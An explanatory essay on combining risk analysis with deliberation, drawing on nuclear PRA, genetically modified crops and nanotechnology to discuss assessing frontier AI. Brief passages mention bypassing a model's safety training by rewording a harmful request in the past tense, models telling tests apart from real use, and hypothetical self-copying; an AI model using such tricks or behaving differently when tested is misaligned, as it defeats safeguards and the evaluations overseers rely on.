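# Combining risk analysis with deliberation: what nuclear energy, biotechnology and nanotechnology teach about advanced AI

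## Why new technologies are hard to judge by numbers alone

Risk analysis is the systematic study of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Deliberation is structured discussion in which people exchange reasons, and may change their views, before they advise or decide. Since the 1970s, regulators and scientists have used both to judge nuclear energy, biotechnology (mainly genetic modification) and nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Many of them expected to rely mainly on calculation, but in several disputes the argument about the technology continued after analysts had finished their calculations.

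Governments and companies now face similar decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. What they can borrow from nuclear energy, biotechnology and nanotechnology depends on why numbers alone were not enough to judge those technologies. In some cases analysts lacked data, and in others they had data but people disagreed about what counted as harm, or nobody had thought of the harm.

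### What "risk" means

Engineers still use a definition from the early 1980s. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to the answers to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers with a list of scenarios. Each line of the list is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk is the whole list:

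R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

People often define risk as probability times consequence, which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of one death and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10,000 deaths both give 0.01 expected deaths a year, yet few people would treat them alike. So Kaplan and Garrick kept the full list of scenarios, with the probability and consequence of each, and drew it as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Because analysts seldom know the frequencies exactly, the full version is a family of curves, each with its own degree of confidence.

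They also distinguished risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, such as the ocean. Crossing it in a rowboat is a much greater risk than crossing it in a liner. In the notation above, a hazard is the same list without the probabilities.

Even a perfect list of risks doesn't determine what to do. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable when considered in isolation. People take risks in return for benefits, and they have reason to stop if they can get the same benefit more safely. A decision-maker therefore has to compare the costs, benefits and risks of each option.

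### Four states of knowledge

The triplets assume that analysts can name the outcomes and reasonably judge how likely they are. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, used these two conditions to distinguish four states, according to whether people feel confident about the probabilities, the outcomes, both or neither.

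When analysts are confident about both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, they face risk in the strict sense, and probabilities represent their knowledge well. One of Kaplan and Garrick's reactor examples, a turbine trip, in which the turbine shuts down, fits this case. Operators have records of how often this happens. An analyst can start with what engineers know about the design and with the history of similar plants, then use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence) to take into account the number of trips at the plant in question.

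Uncertainty, in Stirling's usage, means that people can name the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for assigning probabilities to them. Many nanomaterials fit this description. They could harm the health of workers or consumers, but the likelihood depends on how toxic a material is and how much of it people are exposed to. Linkov, Trump and colleagues observed in *Moving Towards Comparative, Collaborative, and Integrative Risk Governance for Emerging Technologies* that analysts typically lack such data for new materials.

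Scholars disagree about whether probabilities can represent uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, which is measured over repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief. On that view, probability is meant for cases where data are lacking. The philosopher Dominic Roser made a similar argument about climate policy. As *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises it, policymakers almost always have subjective probabilities of some kind, and they should use even poor ones if those are the best available.

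Stirling objected to presenting one such number as the answer, though he did not deny that anyone can write one down. Kaplan and Garrick relied on the principle that two rational people with identical information must assign identical probabilities. That assumption causes little trouble for turbine trips, where a long record soon outweighs whatever the analyst believed at the start. For a new nanomaterial, the probability depends almost entirely on the starting belief, and two careful toxicologists may start with very different beliefs. Roser's advice still helps someone who has to decide tomorrow. But under uncertainty a probability represents somebody's judgement, and a decision-maker needs to see how far other people's judgements differ from it.

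Estimates can vary greatly even in a mature field. *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature* by Stirling, compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, and a minister who read only one study would not have known how much the results varied. Results across the studies differed by orders of magnitude, and the overlapping ranges could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

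A different difficulty, ambiguity, arises when people disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them matter. In Stirling's example, the controversy over genetically modified crops, some participants worried about human health, others about ecosystems, small farmers' livelihoods or corporate control of seeds through intellectual property. Two people may agree on everything that happened after a crop's release and still disagree about whether it was harmful. Probabilities cannot represent this disagreement, because someone must pick out an outcome before assigning it a probability. Kaplan and Garrick's *x* can include several kinds of damage at once, such as deaths and lost property, but someone must still choose the kinds and, to produce a single ranking, weigh them against each other. Stirling pointed to Nobel-winning work on rational choice which proved that no general form of analysis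 can guarantee a uniquely best answer under ambiguity.

That leaves ignorance, where people cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. AI offers many examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 30 writers with guidance from over 100 experts, concluded that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail, partly because people use these systems for so many purposes. Researchers found, for example, that they could get past a model's safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Testers can add a trick like this to their checks only after somebody has found it.

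Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US calculation of nuclear accident risks, complained that the true list of scenarios is infinite and that the study might have missed the dangerous ones. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about the method but noted that it applies equally to any alternative to building reactors. They proposed adding a category called "other" for the missing scenarios and estimating its frequency from the fact that none of them has happened yet.

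This depends heavily on experience. Suppose an analyst starts by treating all frequencies as equally likely, and then sees no event of the "other" kind in *T* years of operation. Bayes' theorem then gives 95% confidence that the frequency is below about 3/*T* a year. After 1,000 plant-years, that limit is about 0.003 a year. After one year with a new technology, it is about three a year, which offers little reassurance. The calculation also doesn't estimate how much damage an unimagined scenario would do.

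Stirling's four states describe how people regard their knowledge, and a single technology can involve all of them. The practical danger is treating everything as risk in the strict sense. Stirling's examples are damage to the ozone layer and the spread of "mad cow" and related diseases, where people outside formal risk assessment noticed the early warnings first.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for more knowledge about a new technology can make the technology harder to change. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could change its course cheaply but cannot foresee the effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories, customers have formed habits and governments have written rules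 around the technology, so changing it has become slow and expensive.

The missing nanomaterial data illustrate the early half of the dilemma. The later half is illustrated by what economists call lock-in, in which a society that has committed itself to one path gives the alternatives little money or attention. Stirling's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, narrow-gauge railways and the light-water reactor, the water-cooled design that came to dominate nuclear power. The stakes are much higher with a reactor than with a keyboard that slows typing, because a country that regrets its choice of reactor has decades of investment to write off.

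A dispute over a hazardous-waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, shows the dilemma at the scale of one plant. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, explains that the definitive risk analysis was to wait for test burns, so the developers had to build the incinerator first. Opponents feared that so much money would by then have gone into construction and testing that the government could not refuse the plant, whatever the analysts found. Some neighbours therefore distrusted the whole assessment. Better data from the burns could not answer their objection, because they objected to building the plant before the analysis was done.

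Stirling suggested asking different questions about a new technology early on: how reversible its effects are, how easily industry and government could change direction later, and whether it would be wise to support several approaches at once. People can often discuss these questions usefully before they can estimate any probabilities, though caution also means that some benefits come late or never.

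### What people count as risk

Even if analysts had good numbers, they would still need to know how much risk is too much. In 1969, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed inferring the answer from past behaviour. He thought economic data reveal the trade-offs between risk and benefit that a society has come to accept.

Starr measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure and compared it with the average yearly benefit to each person involved. He separated voluntary activities from involuntary ones, such as living near a hazardous industry. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”* reports that this comparison led to the conclusion that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones, and that the conclusion shaped later risk criteria. Starr acknowledged that deaths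 were only a first measure and that a fuller study would include disabilities and other costs.

Researchers can infer people's preferences from statistics or, as Otway and Cohen (1975) noted in *Revealed Preferences*, survey people directly. In a study published in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants rated the present risk of each, its benefit, and the level of risk they would find acceptable. They also rated nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people take it on voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how much dread it arouses.

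The results went against Starr's premise. Participants thought most current risks were unacceptably high, so existing levels were a poor guide to what they accepted. Perceived risk also did not rise consistently with perceived benefit. Participants did, however, call higher levels of risk acceptable where they saw greater benefits, which supports one form of Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk for more benefit. The nine characteristics reduced to two underlying dimensions, which helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit.

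Seventy-six members of one organisation are not a representative sample of the public, but the same researchers also gave the rating scales to students, members of another club and experts, and the average ratings were similar. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every undesirable characteristic, including dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control, while X-rays did not, although they also involve radiation. Later work added fairness to the list, because people object when some bear the risks and others get the benefits.

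In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer examined the charge, which she traced to Zeckhauser and Viscusi, that society manages risk badly. Critics suspect that officials overreact to unlikely but vivid dangers, such as nuclear accidents, and neglect voluntary risks. If so, officials spend money on reassuring the public when it could have prevented more deaths elsewhere. Slovic and others replied that the public's concerns can't be dismissed as ignorance or irrationality, because people are responding to features of a hazard that technical assessments capture poorly.

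Both sides have a point, because they are partly talking about different things. Statistics can correct someone who believes that a technology kills thousands of people a year when it kills ten. But someone who knows the figure may still think it worse to impose a risk on people than to let them choose it, and that is not a factual error. *Understanding Risk* describes a disagreement of this second kind over Yucca Mountain, Nevada, where the federal government proposed to bury nuclear waste. The government's studies estimated leakage, but a more exact estimate could not have settled why a region with no nuclear power plants, and already home to the national nuclear test site, should take the waste at all, which is what many opponents were asking.

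Even Kaplan and Garrick, who had strong professional reasons to defend calculation, also did not draw a clean line between real and perceived risk. They recalled that some people had put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They wrote that an "absolute" risk always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk.

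### Qualitative and deliberative methods

Qualitative and deliberative methods differ, although people tend to recommend them interchangeably when numbers fall short. A qualitative method describes or ranks risks in words, categories or scenarios without assigning probabilities. One analyst can do this alone, for instance by marking a hazard "high" on a chart. A method is deliberative if it involves people exchanging reasons.

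Deliberation can make heavy use of numbers. Stirling gives the example of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. Its members study formal analysis alongside other accounts of economic conditions, and published reports set out their differing recommendations and the reasons for each.

The two kinds of method address different problems. A category such as "high" avoids false precision where probabilities have no firm basis, but it doesn't address concerns the analyst left out. Discussion can bring in those concerns if the people who hold them take part, but it can't supply missing toxicity data. It can also hide disagreement as thoroughly as any calculation. Stirling, who had sat on committees on toxic substances, described members spending hours negotiating a single interpretation when a record of their differences would have been more accurate.

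### How developers assess frontier AI in 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on benchmarks and other standardised capability tests, and on red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to expose its weaknesses. These results mostly concern hazard in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, since a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack does not measure the probability that someone will carry one out. Researchers have adapted probabilistic methods for advanced AI, but computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, as mature safety-critical industries often must. The tests have also become less dependable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which commonly include capability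 thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a developer promises further safeguards. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", which closely resembles Collingridge's. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and no established mechanism exists for validating their decisions before release.

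## Calculating accident probabilities

In the 1960s, nuclear officials wanted to know how likely a reactor core was to melt, but they had no record of such accidents in commercial reactors. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) instead breaks an accident down into smaller failures that do have a record, such as a valve that sticks or a pump that doesn't start. Analysts then calculate how often those failures would combine into an accident. Researchers are now trying to do the same for frontier AI.

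### From a power cut to a risk estimate

A PRA begins with an initiating event, a disturbance that the plant's safety systems have to handle. Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. The pumps that cool the core then need power from an emergency generator. The plant has two of these, a main one and a backup, and either is enough.

An event tree traces what could happen after a power cut, with a fork at each safety system. If the main generator starts, the core stays cool. If it doesn't, the backup has to start, and if the backup fails too, the core overheats. The analyst calculates how often this would happen by multiplying the frequency of power cuts by the probability of each failure along the path.

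A fault tree supplies those probabilities by working backwards from a failure to its causes. The causes meet at "and" gates, where all of them must occur, or "or" gates, where any one is enough. Say that in 1,000 attempts to start the main generator, a flat battery stops it five times, a switch that a technician left off stops it four times, and contaminated fuel stops it once. These causes meet at an "or" gate, so the analyst adds them and gets ten failures in 1,000, or one in 100. If the backup is equally reliable, and the two fail independently, the core overheats once in 100,000 years:

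0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

But suppose that both generators draw fuel from the same tank. Bad fuel causes only a tenth of the main generator's failures, but it then stops the backup as well. The backup now fails in about 10% of the cases where the main generator has failed, and the core overheats once in 10,000 years:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It makes the accident ten times as frequent even though each generator is as reliable as before, so testing the generators separately would not reveal the problem.

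The analyst next needs a consequence model, which estimates how much radioactive material escapes, where the wind carries it and how many people it harms. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) shows how much a single medical assumption can change the estimated number of deaths. The reactor study it reviewed assumed that, with careful supportive treatment, a radiation dose of 510 rads would kill half of those exposed within 60 days. With minimal treatment, 340 rads would kill half, and about three times as many people would die.

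Since nobody knows these inputs exactly, analysts give each one a range. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a spread of possible accident frequencies, and people can easily misread a summary of it. Suppose the median (the middle value) is one accident in 100,000 years, with a 5% chance that the true frequency is more than ten times higher. If the spread follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about 2.7 times the median, because the few very high values pull it up.

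### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an upper limit for the damage from a large reactor accident. It gave no probability, because people at the time did not think anyone could estimate one. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's essay *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock explains that by 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that engineers could apply to reactors. Some officials hoped to use them to prove that reactors were safe. Congress also needed advice on whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents.

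Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Saul Levine of the commission's staff directed the work, which took three years and cost $3 million. By the time they finished, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over the old commission's safety role, and it released their report as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

The press release described the risk as very low. It stated that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, and that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to cause fatal accidents. It also stated that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year would cause so few delayed illnesses, apart from thyroid nodules, that doctors would struggle to detect them.

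These comparisons between reactors and other human activities depended on the absolute figure for reactor risk, which was the hardest part of the study to get right. An engineer who only wants to know whether valves or pumps contribute more to the risk of a meltdown can tolerate a good deal of error, particularly if it affects both estimates equally. Rasmussen's team had limited data for the absolute figure, but, as Wellock notes, the executive summary presented it so confidently that it hid the uncertainty.

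### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the regulator with misgivings, particularly about the executive summary. In 1977 the regulator appointed seven reviewers, chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some of the reviewers had criticised the study, some had defended it and others had played no part in the dispute.

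Lewis and colleagues concluded that the method was sound and that the regulator should use it more. They argued that event trees and fault trees are ways of applying logic, so it makes no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. The study had also helped engineers find weak points. In one of the two reactors that Rasmussen's team examined in detail, the largest contributor to the probability of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction. Engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected reactors by the time of the review.

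The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty by putting it at a factor of five. They did not have time to produce a better figure.

Their most damaging example concerned common-cause failure. Operators shut down a reactor by inserting control rods, and the study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). If, on the other hand, one rod's failure means in 1% of cases that all of them fail, the answer is one in a million (10⁻⁶). Rasmussen's team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

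√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to believe that the truth lay midway between the upper and lower bounds on a logarithmic scale, and wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low and pulled the answer down. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher.

Operating experience gave a better check on whether rods would go in when needed. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the shutdown system inoperable, which was one such failure in 659 reactor-years. If operators test monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. At that rate, the chance that the system is inoperable when needed is about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

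The study had also extended its results from two reactors to 100 without allowing for all the differences among the reactors. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt tenfold, but many other reactors in 1975 lacked it. The reviewers also doubted the claim that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the total.

Other errors overstated the risk. The study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and many of its inputs included cautious regulatory assumptions. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, argued that the results were probably quite pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. The institute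 had an interest in that conclusion, but Lewis's group had not ruled it out.

The reviewers disagreed about accident sequences that nobody had thought of. They accepted that an event tree can never be mathematically complete, and that analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. Nobody had found a new sequence since 1975 that doubled or tripled the study's total, which some members took as a sign that the omissions were modest. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that applying the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant could make anyone highly confident that a core melt was much rarer than experience alone could show.

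The regulator responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use the study's figures to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took account of the criticisms, but they could not base any regulatory decision mainly on those figures.

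Much of the audience paid attention only to the withdrawal. On American television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* called it a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy. A later director of reactor regulation at the agency recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island and risk-informed regulation

Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of cooling water and mistakes by operators. Rasmussen's team had listed both among the important contributors to meltdown risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the agency's research and regulatory groups did not adequately reflect that finding in their priorities. Government inquiries after the accident called for more risk assessment, and PRA gradually recovered its standing.

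The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls the study prophetic. That is fair to its ranking of accident types, but the accident at Three Mile Island gave much less support to its estimate of overall risk. According to Lewis's group, the upper limit that a few hundred reactor-years of experience could set on the frequency of core melts was less than 100 times the study's estimate. That implies a chance of somewhat more than 1% of seeing a core melt in all the operation up to then. An accident that unlikely is a reason to doubt the estimate, though one event can't establish a frequency. Three Mile Island also gave critics good reason to object to the soothing tone of the executive summary. The people who had used the study to reassure the public often worked in the same agency as those who had ignored its warnings about small leaks.

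By 1982, the regulator's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, described PRA as important to licensing reviews, safety requirements, new designs and inspection priorities. Wellock suggests that analysts did better work once they no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

They also found things that the original study had underrated. In NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of five American plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed failures that experience had uncovered since 1975, including leaking seals on coolant pumps and dependencies between systems. Analysts had also learned of new ways to rescue a reactor during an accident. The commission warned readers to view any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution, partly because the analysis might not cover some events. The first answer in the generator example above, which assumed that the two machines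 fail independently, equals that limit.

American regulators now call their approach "risk-informed". They consider the results of a PRA alongside other engineering evidence and safety requirements, and don't decide a case on a probability alone. The 1979 instruction about the principal basis for decisions was an early version of the same idea. Regulators decide separately what level of risk to accept, because the calculation cannot settle that question.

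### Risk models for AI

A nuclear analyst can list a generator's parts and look up how often they fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers cannot divide a modern AI model into separate parts with known failure rates. It adds that developers change models after release, and that a model may find ways to pursue its objective that its designers did not anticipate. The paper compares a traditional risk assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

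Their adaptation therefore begins with features of the AI system, which they call aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors work forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, using bands that span orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

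Assessors use their judgement to estimate the numbers, based on tests, other evidence and reference examples. For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If the highest plausible value for each probability is ten times the lowest, the highest value for the product is a thousand times the lowest.

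Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to produce more specific figures, such as the probability that AI-enabled cyberattacks will cause more than a given amount of damage in a year. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
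3. Estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on tests of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each number in the scenario.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

An invented case shows how the parts fit together. Fifty criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. Each attack has five stages, each with a 40% chance of success, and does $1 million of damage if all five succeed. About ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed, causing about $10 million in damage. If AI raises the chance of success at every stage to 50%, about 31 attempts succeed and the damage roughly triples. Because the chances multiply, a modest improvement at each stage produces a large increase in risk, which a single test score would not show.

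The stages of an attack can depend on a common factor, just as the generators depended on a shared fuel tank. Suppose the experts say 50% because they think AI is equally likely to turn out very useful to attackers, with a 70% chance of success at every stage, or not very useful, with a 30% chance. Averaging over the two cases gives about 85 successful attacks a year instead of 31, so a model that treats the stages as independent would miss most of the expected damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independence, and that the assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

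Modellers can include such links, but this requires many more estimates. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be connected, and ten inputs have 45. Jackson, Raman and others have proposed using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. Modellers may then have to estimate 1,024 separate probabilities for an event with ten yes-or-no causes, one for each combination of causes. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack and attackers changing theirs in response.

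Most of the numbers in Murray and colleagues' method come from experts, who give a most likely value and a range. Because few people know both AI and the field at risk, Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as simulated experts. This is cheaper, but it relies on AI systems to help judge the danger of AI systems.

Murray and colleagues describe their method as validated through extensive application to cyberattacks. That application shows that people can carry out the six steps and get an answer, but not that the answer is right. They acknowledge that empirical validation is difficult because data on harm linked to AI are scarce. They also want the method to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, where the data are better.

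The whole field has this problem. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, note that AI risk models can't be compared with past records, as an insurer's flood model can, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so some of these doubts come from people who build the models. The paper suggests checking pieces of a model instead. For example, researchers could give novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI system, measure how much better they do at a set task, and compare the result with the improvement assumed in the risk model.

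### When the list of failures is incomplete

Rasmussen's team examined the possible sequences of events in a reactor and kept only those that ended in a melted core. Analysts of frontier AI have no such single end point. The same system might help someone break into a bank, give a patient dangerous advice or copy itself to another computer, and people keep finding new uses for it. Many researchers therefore consider event trees and fault trees the wrong tools for AI, since both work only if analysts can list the possible failures and put limits on them.

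If the purpose is to show that an AI system is safe, I think... the objection succeeds.

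## Joining analysis and deliberation

An analyst's list of failures may omit one because nobody has thought of it, or because the analyst hasn't asked the people who know about it. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on sheep pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials assured farmers that the problem would last only a few weeks, because government scientists assumed that the soil would quickly trap the caesium. According to the National Research Council's *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of *Understanding Risk* (1996), this assumption suited the clay soils of southern England, but the grass in Cumbria's acidic soils kept taking up caesium, which the sheep then ate. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs out of the valleys, which the farmers thought preposterous because the fields had no fences.

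*Understanding Risk* calls for people with such knowledge to take part before analysts settle their assumptions. It recommends an analytic-deliberative process, in which participants deliberate to set the questions for analysis, use the results to inform further deliberation, and repeat both steps as many times as the decision requires.

### Why a summary at the end was not enough

The National Research Council committee's original, more modest task was to improve "risk characterisation", the step at which staff turn a finished assessment into something that officials and the public can use. An influential 1983 report had treated this step as a summary, in which analysts combine estimates of people's exposure with estimates of the harm from each dose. In *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the committee called that view "seriously deficient".

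One of its examples was dioxin, a toxic by-product of waste incineration and some industrial processes. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin's health risks. Staff condensed 2,000 pages on research that had cost an estimated $1 billion into a 96-page risk characterisation. If cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, one form of dioxin is among the most potent carcinogens known. On another reading of the same data it could be much less dangerous, and the reassessment didn't settle which was right.

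Even a definite answer would have been of limited use to officials, who were likely to need it for decisions such as where to put incinerators and how to clean up contaminated land. Such places contain many other chemicals, and the neighbours may also worry about property values or think their town already has more than its share of pollution. In the committee's terms, an agency has to get the right science as well as get the science right. This is a little hard on the EPA, since a general study of dioxin has to serve many decisions and can't address every town's concerns.

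### What analysis and deliberation each contribute

In *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, the National Research Council committee argued that deliberation should begin before the analysis is complete, and that it contributes knowledge as well as helping to make the final choice. A dispute about drinking water illustrates both points.

Water suppliers add chlorine to kill microbes, but chlorine reacts with natural organic matter in the water to form by-products that can cause cancer. In 1992 and 1993 the EPA invited interested groups, some of which might otherwise have sued it, to negotiate a rule. The agency had framed the problem as a trade-off between cancer and infection, which it would resolve by capping the by-products. Some negotiators disagreed, because chlorine would have less organic matter to react with if suppliers protected the land around reservoirs or filtered the water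 first.

The negotiators took this idea to their technical advisers, who organised a workshop with 23 specialists. New data suggested that protecting the land would help but not be enough. The negotiators never agreed on one definition of the problem, but they agreed on what a solution had to achieve, including affordable water and protection for vulnerable people. In the end they proposed both a cap and a pollution-prevention rule, which nobody had expected at the start. They lacked data on microbes in untreated water. With a legal deadline approaching, they proposed provisional limits and a requirement that large suppliers collect the missing data, so that regulators could reconsider the limits a few years later.

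Deliberation can also add to the outcomes that analysts study. State officials in Pennsylvania planned to calculate the extra health risk from a proposed soil-treatment plant in Chester, a largely poor and African American city that already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator. Community representatives objected that this ignored the pollution already there. The EPA's regional office agreed to study the combined risk, a factual question that the original assessment would have missed. Analysis can also help to shorten the list of outcomes to study. If a state were considering a rule on radon, a radioactive gas, in well water, a quick survey of who uses the affected wells would show whether unequal exposure deserves a full study.

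Gathering information also requires judgement. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by accidental deaths per thousand miners. Both figures are correct, and they differ because each miner was producing more coal. An energy minister who needs a certain amount of coal may prefer the first measure, while a union leader has good reason to prefer the second. An analyst who reports only one has taken a side, perhaps without noticing. People on the spot can also check analysts' assumptions. For example, analysts may assume that farm workers wear protective gear around pesticides, but the workers know how often they do.

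For the synthesis, the committee described a three-step model that Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, had developed with colleagues. Interest groups first name the outcomes that concern them. Experts then write up estimates of how each option would affect those outcomes, and some of them explain their differing views on video. Finally, a citizens' panel watches the videos, questions experts and makes a recommendation. Nobody tries to give the panel a single authoritative account of the evidence. The committee liked the model but thought it had been used too rarely for them to recommend it with confidence.

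### Judging the process and fitting it to the decision

The committee proposed five criteria for success and considered each of them necessary but not sufficient:

- The analysis meets high scientific standards and respects the uncertainty.
- It addresses the significant concerns of officials and affected people.
- Participation is broad enough to bring in the important information and points of view.
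- Participants are satisfied that the organisers took their views into account and that they could influence how the problem was defined.
- The final account gives an accurate and balanced picture of what people know, don't know and disagree about.

Few decisions need their own full process of analysis and deliberation. A blood bank, for example, can't hold a public meeting about each donor. For routine decisions like these, the National Research Council committee suggested in *Implementing the New Approach* that officials deliberate about the general procedure, use it thousands of times, allow appeals and review it periodically. Choosing a national nuclear-waste site does need the full process, because the decision is a one-off and affects many people for a very long time. Power plants fall in between, since each one has wide effects but raises issues officials have seen before.

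Before starting, staff should make a provisional diagnosis that covers what people know about the hazard, who might suffer from it, what the law allows, and how much time and money they have. Controversy is likely if some people get the benefits while others bear the risk, if the hazard arouses dread, or if the public distrusts the agency. *Principles for Risk Characterization* advises agencies to start by presuming that affected people will take part at every step, and to require a justification from anyone who wants to exclude them.

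Wider participation doesn't always lead to more caution. The US Food and Drug Administration had become reluctant to approve trials of new drugs without extensive animal testing. During the AIDS epidemic, activists and doctors persuaded it to create faster procedures for certain cases, because assumptions that made sense for other drugs did not necessarily apply to drugs for people with AIDS.

### Matching the discussion to the problem

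The committee doubted that anyone could sort risk decisions into a few types and prescribe a procedure for each. Renn and the political scientist Andreas Klinke were more optimistic. Their *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (2006) built on a classification by a German scientific advisory council and proposed making analytic-deliberative processes part of regulation. Renn also led the development of a similar framework for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss non-profit organisation. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025) recounts the council's history from its founding in 2003 to its closure two decades later.

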